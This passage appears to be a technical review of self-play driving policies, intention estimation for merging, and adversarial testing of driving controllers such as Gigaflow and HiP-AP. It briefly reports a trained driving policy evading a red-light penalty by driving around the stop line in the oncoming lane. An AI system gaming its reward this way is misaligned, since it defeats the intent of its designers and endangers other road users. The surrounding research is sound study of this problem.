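Slowness doesn't guarantee safety either. The earlier drone generalist took 54% to 66% longer per lap than the new one on the three standard tracks it could finish, and it still failed on nearly every new track. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy with adjustable caution. Among IDM drivers, the aggressive setting had the most collisions, but the cautious setting had slightly more than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic leads to dangerous encounters.

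### Self-play and the drivers it produces

Designing drivers one at a time is slow, and the engineer may overlook the style that matters. Self-play avoids some of this work by training a policy among copies of itself, so the traffic improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's use of this method in a simulator called Gigaflow. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

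Gigaflow draws new reward weights for each car at the start of every episode, because copies of the same network with identical rewards would all drive alike. The weights set how much a car is penalized for colliding, braking hard, leaving its lane or running a red light. The network receives the weights of the car it is driving as an input, but not those of other cars. The same network therefore drives some cars cautiously and others through red lights, and a rare few drive against traffic.

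The simulator also varies the cars' sizes, from the footprint of a pedestrian to a vehicle 7 m long, and how strongly they respond to the controls. Up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. These cars otherwise drive normally, so their lapses are unpredictable. The training data excludes these cars' own experience, so the network learns to drive around them without learning to imitate them. The developers wanted a defensive driver that doesn't need others to cooperate.

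Of the experiments here, Gigaflow comes closest to the generalist described in Kamran's abstract, because it combines varied drivers with imperfect information. It adds noise to the car's own state and movements, and hides part of the map and all but the nearest 20 road users. Kamran's experiments instead add noise to the measured positions and speeds of other cars.

The network has no memory, which is surprising for a task where drivers' intentions are hidden. It receives the positions and speeds of other cars at one moment, but not their accelerations, so it can't infer a driver's style from several seconds of behavior. At each step, it can only choose an action that suits the mix of drivers who might produce the present scene. In staged tests, it turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when the car didn't. It probably copes with unfamiliar drivers by reacting to what they have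 already done, while leaving enough room for what they might do next.

### Gigaflow on benchmarks it had not trained on

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three independent benchmarks without further training. It beat the previous best system on each, even though that system had been trained or designed specifically for the benchmark.

| Benchmark | How the other cars drive | Roads | Gigaflow's result |
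|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | fixed rules with lane changes, plus staged hazards | related to the training maps | driving scores of 92 to 99 on three sets of routes |
| nuPlan | IDM, along lane centres | new | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
| Waymax | IDM, along paths that people drove | new | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios |

The CARLA score combines route completion with penalties for infractions and has a maximum of 100. Gigaflow trained on 128 stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps, so CARLA's roads were not fully new to it. The drivers were new in all three benchmarks, because none of the rules that control them appeared in training.

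Most of the remaining collisions were hard to blame on the policy. In nuPlan, the developers attributed nine of the 15 to faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four to pedestrians who didn't react, and two to other cars that ran red lights. In Waymax, they judged only five of the 187 avoidable and the policy's fault. In one of these, the policy was evading an IDM car approaching fast from behind. These are the developers' own judgments, but others can check them because the developers released videos of all the reported infractions.

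These results are the strongest evidence against Kamran's claim. Taken literally, the claim is false, at least in simulation, because this generalist policy performed well in three kinds of traffic it had never encountered.

It is less certain how new the traffic was to the policy. IDM controlled the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax, although the paper's abstract describes driving "amidst human drivers". Human recordings supplied only the cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. Cars that follow IDM's formula are fairly predictable and may be easier to handle than the erratic drivers in Gigaflow's training. The benchmarks show that the policy can cope with simpler driving styles than those it trained with, which is useful but less demanding than coping with more unusual ones.

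Gigaflow's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in long simulated drives. This result is more famous but is weaker evidence, because every car in the test ran the same network, with reward weights that the developers set to put safety first. They also reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements. The result therefore measures how reliably the policy drives among careful copies of itself.

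### Scale or the kind of variety

Self-play without varied rewards gives a very different result. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy for 10¹¹ steps among copies that all had the same simple reward. The policy almost never caused a collision among those copies, but its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high among IDM cars and didn't fall steadily as training went on. A more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane position widened the gap.

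Some well-trained policies therefore can't handle IDM traffic, which makes Gigaflow's results more impressive. Their failures also show that a policy can train for a very long time and still drive well only among the kinds of drivers it trained with.

A comparison with hand-written planners suggests, though, that part of the loss may come from harder traffic. The benchmark score ranges from 0 to 100, and a run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. PDM is a planner that generates 15 IDM-style plans and chooses the best.

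| Planner for the ego vehicle | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 (−22%) | 38.8 (−35%) |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 (−17%) | 20.6 (−29%) |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 (−27%) | 12.1 (−41%) |

The percentages compare each score with the first column. Neither hand-written planner had trained with the self-play cars, yet both lost about as large a share of their score as the learned policy did. The self-play cars seem to be easier for all three to drive among. These scores alone don't show overfitting, so the main evidence for it is the collision rate, for which Distelzweig and colleagues single out the learned policy. On these interactive scenes, the learned policy also kept the highest score of the three in every kind of traffic, so overfitting did not make it worse than the hand-written planners.

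Scale may also help explain Gigaflow's success, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to its varied rewards. Their own training ran for 10¹¹ steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 320 years of driving, a thirtieth of Gigaflow's total. Several of Gigaflow's skills, such as merging several blocked lanes into one, became reliable only after between 10¹¹ and 10¹² steps. The flat collision rate in the smaller project suggests that more of the same training wouldn't have helped, but a late improvement remains possible.

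Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the opposite combination of varied rewards and less training. To develop a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, they trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a map of the city. One was a Transformer, which compares all the objects in the scene with one another, and the other was a simpler design with a memory.

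| Policy | Rewards of the other cars in training | Driving in training | Scenarios with a collision in Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler network, Tartu | randomised | 630 years | 4.3% |
| Transformer, Tartu | randomised | 57 years | 2.2% |
| Gigaflow | randomised, with erratic drivers | 9,500 years | 0.43% |

The recorded human drives in this benchmark also register collisions in 0.61% of scenarios, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between policies with collision rates below that. Varied rewards were evidently not enough at the smaller scale. The Transformer had about a tenth as much driving experience as the simpler network but collided half as often, so the amount of driving was not decisive by itself either. A fair test of varied rewards would run Gigaflow's training twice at full scale, once with varied rewards and once with fixed ones, and compare the two policies in the same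 unfamiliar traffic.

The Tartu policies also scored far below Gigaflow in CARLA, but other drivers were only a small part of the reason. The Transformer collided with vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost points mainly at traffic lights and stop signs, partly because Sisask and colleagues had not rewarded it for stopping at the signs. It sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. A low score on an unfamiliar benchmark can therefore result more from the reward than from the range of drivers in training.

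They also found that varying the rewards only partly varied how the cars drove. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a quarter of the maximum penalty, all cars avoided the edge equally well, so three quarters of the range produced the same behaviour. Similarly, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of pairs should include such a car. Counting parameter values would therefore overestimate how many driving styles the policy encountered in training.

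Randomising the car's own controls had a more obvious benefit. In each episode, Sisask and colleagues made the steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy requested, without telling the policy. Without this variation, their models made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls. Domain randomisation is most effective for changes like this, which are easy to specify in advance and show up as soon as the car moves. A hidden change in what other drivers mean by slowing down is harder to specify and harder to detect.

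### Conventions that only the copies share

In self-play, copies of a policy learn together, so they can settle on habits that work only among themselves. More kilometres of training may not remove this weakness. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. Another copy of the policy might have resolved the standoff, but CARLA's rule-based car didn't. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

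The same problem is clearer with right of way. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. Giving way like this avoids crashes when both cars run copies of the same policy. But a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and a person on the side road might not expect the main-road car to stop.

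Gigaflow's random reward weights and erratic drivers make such private habits less reliable, which may be one reason for its success. Two later papers, *SHRED* and *TerraZero* (both 2026), argue that Gigaflow's variety is still limited, noting that its agents share the same type of vehicle dynamics. *SHRED* adds that the agents' diversity comes mainly from the inputs to one shared network, whereas its own method gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians different dynamics, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* says Gigaflow is robust to new conditions but was trained only on synthetic maps. Both papers propose rival systems, so they have a reason to stress these limits.

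Other groups still expect large gains from scaling up training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance rose in proportion to training experience. This is compatible with the flat collision rate Distelzweig and colleagues found, because average performance can rise while a policy keeps making the same mistakes with one unfamiliar kind of driver.

Human data can help a policy choose among conventions that work equally well in simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It proposes rewarding a self-play policy for driving as a model of human traffic would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with human data. Even a few recordings could show a policy that people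 on a main road rarely stop for a side road, which it might never learn by driving only with copies of itself.

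## Experiments with separate intention estimates and adaptation

Varied training is meant to prepare a policy for drivers it hasn't encountered. An engineer can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its estimates of what the drivers around it intend to do. This also tests whether wrong estimates cause the policy's failures in new traffic. If they do, supplying the correct intentions should restore its performance.

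Kamran's policies with access to true intentions drove about equally well among early and late brakers, so part of this test has already succeeded. A car on the road has to estimate intentions instead, and a new driving style can mislead its estimator just as it misleads a history-based policy. Kamran's method for coping with unreliable estimates is hidden-parameter adversarial perturbation (HiP-AP).

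### Training with masked intentions

The policy first trains in one environment, where the simulator tells it every driver's true intention. A policy that always received correct labels would learn to trust them completely, so Kamran hides a driver's label whenever the intention would be hard to guess:

$$\tilde\theta_i=\begin{cases}\theta_i & \text{if } |T_i-T_{\text{ego}}|>t_{\text{AP}}\\[2pt] -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

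Here $\theta_i$ is the true intention of driver $i$, and −1 means "unknown". $T_i$ and $T_{\text{ego}}$ are the times at which the two cars would reach the conflict zone at constant speed, and $t_{\text{AP}}$ is a threshold. When the cars would arrive at nearly the same time, a collision is likely and the other driver's plan is least clear, so the policy has to act without the intention label.

"Adversarial" is a strong word for this fixed rule, which Kamran himself describes as a simple model. The term usually refers to a search for the input change that harms a policy most. Kamran gives no threshold for the simulated merges. In later work with recorded traffic, he drew the threshold at random between 0 and 2.5 s for each training episode.

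In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle is 40 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, and another car is 66 m away at 12 m/s.

| Moment | Ego vehicle arrives in | Other car arrives in | Difference | Label with a 1 s threshold | Label with a 2 s threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 s | 5.5 s | 1.5 s | shown | unknown |
| 1 s later, both speeds constant | 3.0 s | 4.5 s | 1.5 s | shown | unknown |
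| 1 s later, ego vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² | 2.4 s | 4.5 s | 2.1 s | shown | shown |

If both cars hold their speed, the difference doesn't change, and with the 2 s threshold the label stays hidden until the merge. To reveal it, the policy must change speed or wait for the other driver to do so. Kamran wants the policy to learn such information-gathering manoeuvres. In the last row, however, the label appears before the other driver has reacted, when a real estimator would have no new evidence. Changing speed to gather information has some basis, since cooperative drivers in the simulator respond only to a clear attempt to merge, but in training the information can arrive too early.

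The mask also prepares the policy for missing labels but not for false ones, because every label it receives in training is correct. In training, a late braker who would arrive three seconds after the ego vehicle is shown to the policy as "cooperative" under a 2 s threshold, even while moving exactly like a driver who will never yield. In new traffic, the estimator might assign high confidence to the wrong label for such a driver, and training has not taught the policy to discount it.

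### Ten rounds of retraining

At deployment, a small neural network replaces the simulator as the source of drivers' intentions, classifying each driver from recent observations. Kamran ran the fixed policy for ten rounds of 100 episodes in each environment. Between rounds, he trained the network on the trajectories recorded so far, labeled with the drivers' true intentions. By the last round, the network had trained on 900 episodes from the same environment in which it was classifying drivers.

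Performance improved greatly between the first round and the last in all three environments, and after some rounds HiP-AP achieved a higher return than both history-based specialists. Because the policy never changed, the improvement must have come mainly from better estimates. This is good evidence for one part of the explanation, that poor estimates of intention lower this policy's return and better ones raise it without retraining.

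The experiment is weaker evidence about new driving styles. Performance began low and climbed in all three environments, including the one where the policy had trained and no driver was unfamiliar. The estimator therefore seems to have started with little or no training. If so, the ten rounds mostly show it learning to estimate drivers' intentions for the first time, rather than recovering from a change of style. To measure that recovery, an engineer would fully train the estimator among drivers who brake early, then compare a frozen copy with a retrained one among drivers who brake late.

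The comparison with the history-based policies was also unequal, because HiP-AP had labelled data from each test environment and the other policies had none. Kamran describes the transfer as zero-shot, which is true of the policy but not of the whole system. A fairer comparison would let the history-based specialists keep learning for the same 1,000 episodes. They might well need more than that, in which case the separate estimator would have the real advantage of needing less data.

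It remains unclear whether HiP-AP beats the generalist. In his results, Kamran claims only that HiP-AP outperforms the two specialists. His chapter conclusion makes the broader claim that it outperforms the "k-Markov baselines", a label that also covers the generalist. But the generalist roughly matched or beat both specialists everywhere, so outperforming them doesn't show that HiP-AP beats the generalist.

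He also argues that separate estimates make training more efficient, but the masked policy took longer to train than the policies he compared it with.

In the worked example with Bayes' rule, an estimator retrained on the unseen style would put the chance of cooperation after slowing at 45% instead of 91%, and at 56% without slowing. Both are far below the 90% needed to make accelerating worthwhile, so a policy with these estimates would wait for everyone and earn 0.875 on average instead of 0.569. It would stop crashing, but it still couldn't tell who will yield, because the drivers' movements don't reveal it.

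How soon they stop depends on what the engineer does with the old data. Suppose the estimator has learned from 10,000 slowing drivers in the old traffic and adds the new cases to them. After 100 slowing drivers in the new traffic, its estimate has dropped only from 90.9% to 90.5%, and the policy is still accelerating. The estimate falls below 90% after about 200, by which time the policy has pulled out in front of some 110 drivers who didn't yield. An estimator that counted only the new cases would react within a few encounters, but its estimates would be much noisier.

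### Beliefs that change within one encounter

A belief about an individual driver can be updated faster than a network's weights. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, tried using such beliefs in simulated traffic moving at about 5 m/s, with gaps sometimes under 2 m. Each driver on the main road has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1, and yields if the ego vehicle's time to the merge point is less than $c$ times the driver's own. For example, a driver with $c$ = 0.5 who is 6 s away yields only if the ego vehicle will arrive in less than 3 s.

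At every half-second step, a filter predicts the driver's next position and speed twice, once assuming full cooperation and once assuming none. It then compares both predictions with the new observation and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the driver is cooperative. The filter allows for prediction errors with standard deviations of 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed. Without that allowance, a single observation would determine whether the driver is cooperative, because the simulated drivers follow their formula exactly.

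In 1,000 test merges, a policy that received these probabilities crashed about 0.6% of the time, roughly the same as one that received the true cooperation levels. A standard policy crashed 2% of the time. Chance variation in the test merges is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the standard policy received only the current positions and speeds, while the probabilities summarise everything observed since the driver came into view. Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from memory, which a history-based policy also has.

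In the same experiment, Bouton and colleagues tested the effect of misreading drivers more cleanly by using a planner that chooses actions by simulating possible futures. It needed no training, so training couldn't affect the comparison. The planner had no collisions when it was given each driver's true cooperation level. When it assumed the same level for everybody, it crashed in far more than 1% of merges, whether that level was 1, 0.5 or 0, where 0 means least willing to yield. Misjudging drivers' intentions can evidently cause crashes on its own, at least for a planner with limited time to compute.

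The belief needs no labels or retraining in a new place, but it does need a correct driver model, and in these tests the filter used the same model as the simulated drivers. Kamran objects that such a simplified model won't hold where drivers move differently. Suppose the model predicts that a cooperative driver slows by 1 m/s every half second and an uncooperative one holds a constant speed. If a cooperative driver brakes late, after holding a constant speed for 2.5 s, a filter using speed alone lowers the chance of cooperation from 50% to 8%. Once the driver brakes as predicted, the estimate takes another 2.5 s to return to 50%. The filter will repeat this error with the next late braker because it updates the belief but not the driver model.

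### Labels that arrive after the encounter

Correcting the driver model requires some record of what drivers intended. *Back to the Future* (Ponnambalam, Kamran and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that intentions often become obvious afterwards. When an episode ends, a hand-written function infers the hidden parameter from what happened and labels the whole episode with it. A predictor trains on these labels. The policy receives the current observation, the prediction and a measure of the predictor's uncertainty, so it can learn to gather more evidence when the prediction is unreliable. HiP-AP's "unknown" label is a coarser way to represent uncertainty.

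*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) provides theoretical support for hindsight labels. With these labels, learning no longer requires certain conditions that would let the learner recover the hidden state from observations alone, because the learner can match each observation with the state revealed later. The labels help with learning, but they can't reveal what an ambiguous driver intends at the moment of merging.

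Ponnambalam and colleagues then tested a case the HiP-AP experiment left unclear, in which the emission function changes but the policy stays fixed. They used a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one, and −1 for listening, which points to the wrong door 15% of the time. They trained a system on this task, raised the error rate to 20%, and retrained only the predictor. The system reached the same performance as one trained from scratch, but sooner.

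A fixed policy can work here because "open a door once the prediction is at least 99% certain" is a sensible rule in both versions. The predictor accounts for the difference in error rate, reaching 99% after three agreeing sounds at the lower rate and four at the higher one. A new driving style can be a much larger change, more like a tiger whose growl usually seems to come from the other door. A predictor reused from the old task would then be confidently wrong, and its stated uncertainty would not reveal the error.

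Reusing the policy also requires that the same policy be best in both environments, as Ponnambalam and colleagues state. The early and late brakers roughly meet this condition. A driver who helps by speeding up to leave room behind does not, if the estimator calls this driver cooperative and the policy has learned to move in front of cooperative drivers. The estimate would be correct, but the policy would dangerously move in front of a car that is speeding up. Labelling drivers by who ended up in front, as Kamran did with recorded traffic, would avoid this particular problem because the helpful driver would be labelled uncooperative.

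Collecting the labels is harder on a real road than in a simulator. Ponnambalam and colleagues point out that whether a driver is cooperative becomes clear only after the car attempts to merge. A car that yields to everyone seldom gets evidence of who would have yielded to it, so its policy may never adapt to traffic that has become more cooperative. The labels also depend on the policy used to collect them. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, some systems with a transferred predictor got worse after seeming to converge. Ponnambalam and colleagues suspect either that a network lost what it had learned earlier or that the new policy produced data unlike the predictor's training data. An estimator trained on reactions to a cautious car could have similar trouble when a more assertive policy takes over.

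### Adapting without labels

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, use neither labels nor the two categories. One network compresses a whole encounter into eight numbers that represent the strategy the other agent will use next time. A second network uses these numbers to predict what happens in the next encounter, including the rewards, and both networks are trained to improve those predictions. In their simulated driving task, another driver always moves into the lane the ego vehicle last used for passing. The policy learned to anticipate this and performed almost as well as one that was given the hidden strategy.

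The researchers also trained a robot arm to defend in air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from where the last shot was blocked. The arm blocked 91% of the final 100 shots with the method, compared with 44% with a standard policy. A human expert then attacked using the same aiming rule. The arm blocked 29 of 40 human shots (73%) with a simpler version of the method and 18 of 40 (45%) with the standard policy.

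The human used a familiar strategy but shot less precisely, which makes this a small physical test of a known intention in a new style. The method kept its lead, but Xie and colleagues judged the full version too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and this failed when humans shot imperfectly. The main problem was apparently how the robot responded to the strategy rather than how it read it, so a better intention estimator wouldn't fix it.

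To work on a motorway, the method would need repeated encounters with the same driver, but most drivers at a merge are strangers. In the first encounter it has no history, so it starts from an empty estimate and doesn't revise it until the next encounter. If local drivers share a style, a sequence of encounters with different people might reveal it, but the experiments didn't test this. A follow-up, *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), rewards the ego agent for keeping its partner's strategy stable between encounters, so that the agent has less to adapt to.

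Meta-learning instead trains the policy's weights to be easy to adapt. A well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for initial weights that a few training steps in a new environment can turn into a good policy. Those steps require experience from the new environment, including rewards. Until they are complete, the policy drives with weights chosen as a starting point for learning. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) contrasts meta-learning with inferring a few hidden values in a shared model, and keeps separate hidden values for the environment, the agent and the reward. A similar model for merging could represent what a driver wants separately from how people in the area tend to drive.

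Recent driving work with meta-learning has tested other kinds of change. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combines a MAML-style starting point with training that keeps the policy's actions, attention and uncertainty similar in the old and new towns of the CARLA simulator. In the town to which the policy adapted, the driving score was 214 with the meta-learned start and 201 without it, and the full system completed 85% of runs. In another town, it completed every run without adaptation, compared with 91% in its training town, so an unfamiliar town isn't necessarily a hard test. The experiments varied the towns, weather and traffic, so they don't show how quickly such a policy would adapt to people who brake late or change lanes to yield.

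### Drivers who change their minds

All of Kamran's drivers keep the same intention throughout an encounter, which Ponnambalam and colleagues call a strong assumption. People easily change their intentions. A driver may slow to let someone in, then close the gap after seeing the other car hesitate, and neither label describes that driver.

Some of these reversals don't require a change of intention. In the model of Bouton and colleagues, a driver with $c$ = 0.5 who is 6 s from the merge point will yield to the ego vehicle if it is 2.8 s from that point, but will ignore it if it slows down and is now 3.5 s away. The behaviour changes while $c$ stays the same, because $c$ describes a rule for responding to the ego vehicle. An estimator of such rules could stay accurate through many apparent changes of mind, but it would still miss a driver who stops yielding because of a phone call or a car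 close behind.

A belief can account for real changes of mind by including a small chance of one at every step, but this makes the belief less certain. For example, the same filter could start at 50% and track a driver who brakes as a cooperative driver should for five readings, then stops braking.

| | After five readings of yielding | Time to fall back to 50% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fixed intention | 92% | 2.5 s |
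| Belief with a 5% chance of change per reading | 87% | 1.5 s |

With the second belief, the policy detects the reversal a second sooner. At the 90% threshold from the worked example, it would also never have accelerated, so it would be safer around fickle drivers and slower around reliable ones. The chance of reversal to allow for has to be estimated from data on local drivers, and it may differ from place to place.

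Hindsight labels work badly when a driver starts to yield and then stops. If that driver closes the gap and ends up in front, the whole episode is labeled uncooperative, including the seconds of real yielding. The estimator then learns that slowing is weak evidence of cooperation, even though the driver may have stopped yielding only because the ego vehicle hesitated. A more hesitant policy would collect more such cases, which would lower the cooperation estimates further and make the policy even more hesitant.

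Kamran's estimator can revise a driver's label during a merge, since it can classify each driver afresh from the latest observations. The policy, however, was trained with fixed intentions. During training, a label could be masked and later reappear, but it never switched from cooperative to uncooperative. The policy was therefore never trained to respond to a label that switches while the car is halfway into a gap.

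## Adversarial tests and the statistics of rare crashes

A driver who stops yielding when the ego vehicle is already halfway into the gap may be too rare to turn up in a test. If this happens once in 100,000 merges, a test of 1,000 merges has a 99% chance of missing it. Engineers can search for such cases with an algorithm that alters the situation, runs the policy, and keeps the alterations that bring the ego vehicle closer to a crash.

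Running a policy in sampled traffic gives an estimate of how often it crashes there. An adversarial search can show that a crash is possible within a set of permitted changes, and it gives engineers an example to replay. It can't show how often that crash would happen, because the algorithm chose the case for its bad outcome. A search that finds no crash is only weak evidence that the policy is safe, since a better algorithm might have found one.

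### Small errors in the policy's observations

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, attacked the policy's observations without changing the traffic. Their policies make an unprotected left turn among IDM cars in the SUMO simulator. Each policy chooses an acceleration based on 26 numbers: the ego vehicle's speed and heading, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of each of the six nearest cars.

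The adversary is a second learned policy, which earns a reward only when the ego vehicle crashes or fails in a similarly dangerous way. It may falsify the 26 numbers on at most five steps of an episode, which lasts up to 30. When it attacks, it names an acceleration $u$ that it wants the car to carry out. A separate procedure then looks for the error $\delta$ that moves the policy's output towards $u$, in 50 small steps:

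$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}\left(\delta-\frac{\epsilon}{50}\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\bigl(u-\pi(s+\delta)\bigr)^2,\;-\epsilon,\;\epsilon\right)$$

Here $s$ is the true observation and $\pi$ is the policy under attack. The clipping keeps the error in each number between −ε and ε.

Errors chosen this way do far more harm than random errors of the same size. Suppose the acceleration depended equally on all 26 numbers. Random errors of ±ε would mostly cancel, and their combined effect would typically be about five times that of a single error. If all 26 errors pushed the acceleration in the same direction, the effect would be 26 times that of a single error. Random signs would line up like that about once in 67 million tries, so a policy can pass tests with graded random noise and still be easy to mislead.

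| Policy | Crashes with no attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| SAC-Lag | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Wei and colleagues' robust policy | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

The robust policy trained alongside the adversary, and half of each training batch came from attacked steps. A constraint limited how much a false observation could change its choice of action. Without an attack, the policy completed every turn but averaged 11.0 m/s, compared with 13.0 m/s for PPO. The protection was strong up to ε = 0.05 and much weaker at 0.07.

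PPO never crashed when its observations were correct, so its crashes under attack were avoidable. But the 82% figure doesn't predict a crash rate on the road, because real sensor errors aren't chosen to do the most damage to a particular network. The size of the errors is hard to judge because Wei and colleagues give ε without units. If they scaled distances by the 200 m detection range and speeds by the 15 m/s maximum, an ε of 0.03 would mean errors of 6 m and 0.45 m/s. That would be six times the distance noise in Kamran's training, but less than a quarter of the speed noise.

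The true worst case may be worse than these figures. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a similar attack without the five-step budget. Their robust policy crashed in 25.5% of episodes at ε = 0.03 but 12.8% at ε = 0.05. Every error allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a perfect search could not have found fewer crashes with the larger bound. Unless they trained a separate policy for each bound, their search at ε = 0.05 missed some crashes.

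### A surrounding car that heads for a crash

Falsifying a policy's observations reveals little about how it handles unfamiliar driving styles, because the other drivers behave as before. Changing how a surrounding car moves is a closer test. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this in nine-second scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rebuilt in the MetaDrive simulator. The tested policy controls steering and acceleration and was trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous controls.

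Their generator starts from a model that forecasts how cars move. For one car in the scene, the model proposes 32 possible paths, and the search picks the one that maximises a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\tau\mid h)\;\times\;P(\tau_{\text{ego}}\mid\tau,h)\;\times\;P(\text{crash}\mid\tau_{\text{ego}},\tau)$$

Here $h$ is the recent history of the scene, $\tau$ is the attacking car's path, and $\tau_{\text{ego}}$ is the path the ego vehicle would take in response. The first factor keeps the attack plausible. Ignoring the middle factor, a wild swerve with a modeled probability of 0.001 scores 0.001 even if a crash is certain. A sharp cut-in with a probability of 0.1 and a 30% chance of a crash scores 0.03, so the search ranks it higher.

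Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 scenes and tested them on 98 others.

| Training scenes | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| With unfiltered attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| With attacks that an expert could survive | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| The same, favouring scenes the policy was likely to fail | 11.8% | 31.4% |

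The attack more than doubled the crash rate of the policy trained only on recorded traffic. Adversarial training lowered the rate in both kinds of traffic, but even the best policy crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial scenes. These policies drove poorly to begin with, so the study shows that such training can help a weak policy, but a good one might gain less.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

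If a car in the next lane suddenly drives into the side of the ego vehicle, we learn nothing about the policy from the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (CARS, 2026) argues that a crash should count only if reasonable driving could have prevented it. Researchers have tried several ways to decide which crashes meet that standard.

Some early work tried to screen out unavoidable crashes before the search began. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) discards recorded scenes in which the ego vehicle never exceeds 1 m/s, because a stationary car can't get out of the way. It also requires that another car come within 10 m of the ego vehicle and not be behind it at that moment. The search can still end in a crash with a different car, so these rules don't guarantee that the ego vehicle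 could have avoided the crash. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) points out that the earlier generators it reviewed did not sort crashes by whether the car could have avoided them.

Other studies sort crashes after generating them. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) labels some types of crash as counter-intuitive, such as a rear impact at extremely high speed. Its own method generated no crashes of these types, while a method aimed only at causing crashes generated some. But the labels describe how natural a crash looks, and a natural-looking crash can still be unavoidable.

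*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses an explicit rule. A crash was avoidable if, at any instant, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side, or if the clear road ahead was longer than

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5$$

in metres, with the speed $v$ in m/s. At 15 m/s, that is 18.8 m. The formula leaves out reaction time. Taken literally, "at any instant" is also very generous: a car that cuts in 5 m ahead would count as avoidable if the road had been clear a second earlier, before anyone could know what was coming. The paper itself calls the resulting rate "weak evidence" of a correctable fault.

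Mei and colleagues had a hand-written expert driver attempt each attack. An attack passed if the expert avoided a crash and completed at least 85% of the route. They then trained the generator on pairs of attacks to prefer the ones the expert survived. The number of unsolvable attacks dropped from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained just as close.

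The expert can misjudge whether an attack is solvable in both directions. It has access to every car's upcoming movements, so it can brake for a driver whose intention no real car could have inferred in time. Some of the attacks it solves may therefore be unsolvable for a policy that has to guess intentions. The expert also stays in its lane and can respond to a threat only by braking or speeding up, so it may fail where swerving would have worked.

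Filtering out unsolvable attacks made little measurable difference to the trained policy. It lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic from 16.0% to 14.8%, a difference of about one scene in 98 and less than the spread between training runs. Only 4% of the original attacks were unsolvable, so there was little to remove.

### Does training on one attack help against another?

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained policies against three kinds of attack and tested each policy on all three. CAT, which also supplied the unfiltered attacks in the study by Mei and colleagues, picks dangerous paths from a forecasting model. The rule-based attack follows a hand-written procedure. SAGE, the paper's own generator, has a setting that adjusts the balance between realism and aggression.

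| Attacks in training | Crashes under CAT | Crashes under rule-based attack | Crashes under SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 46.1% | 44% |
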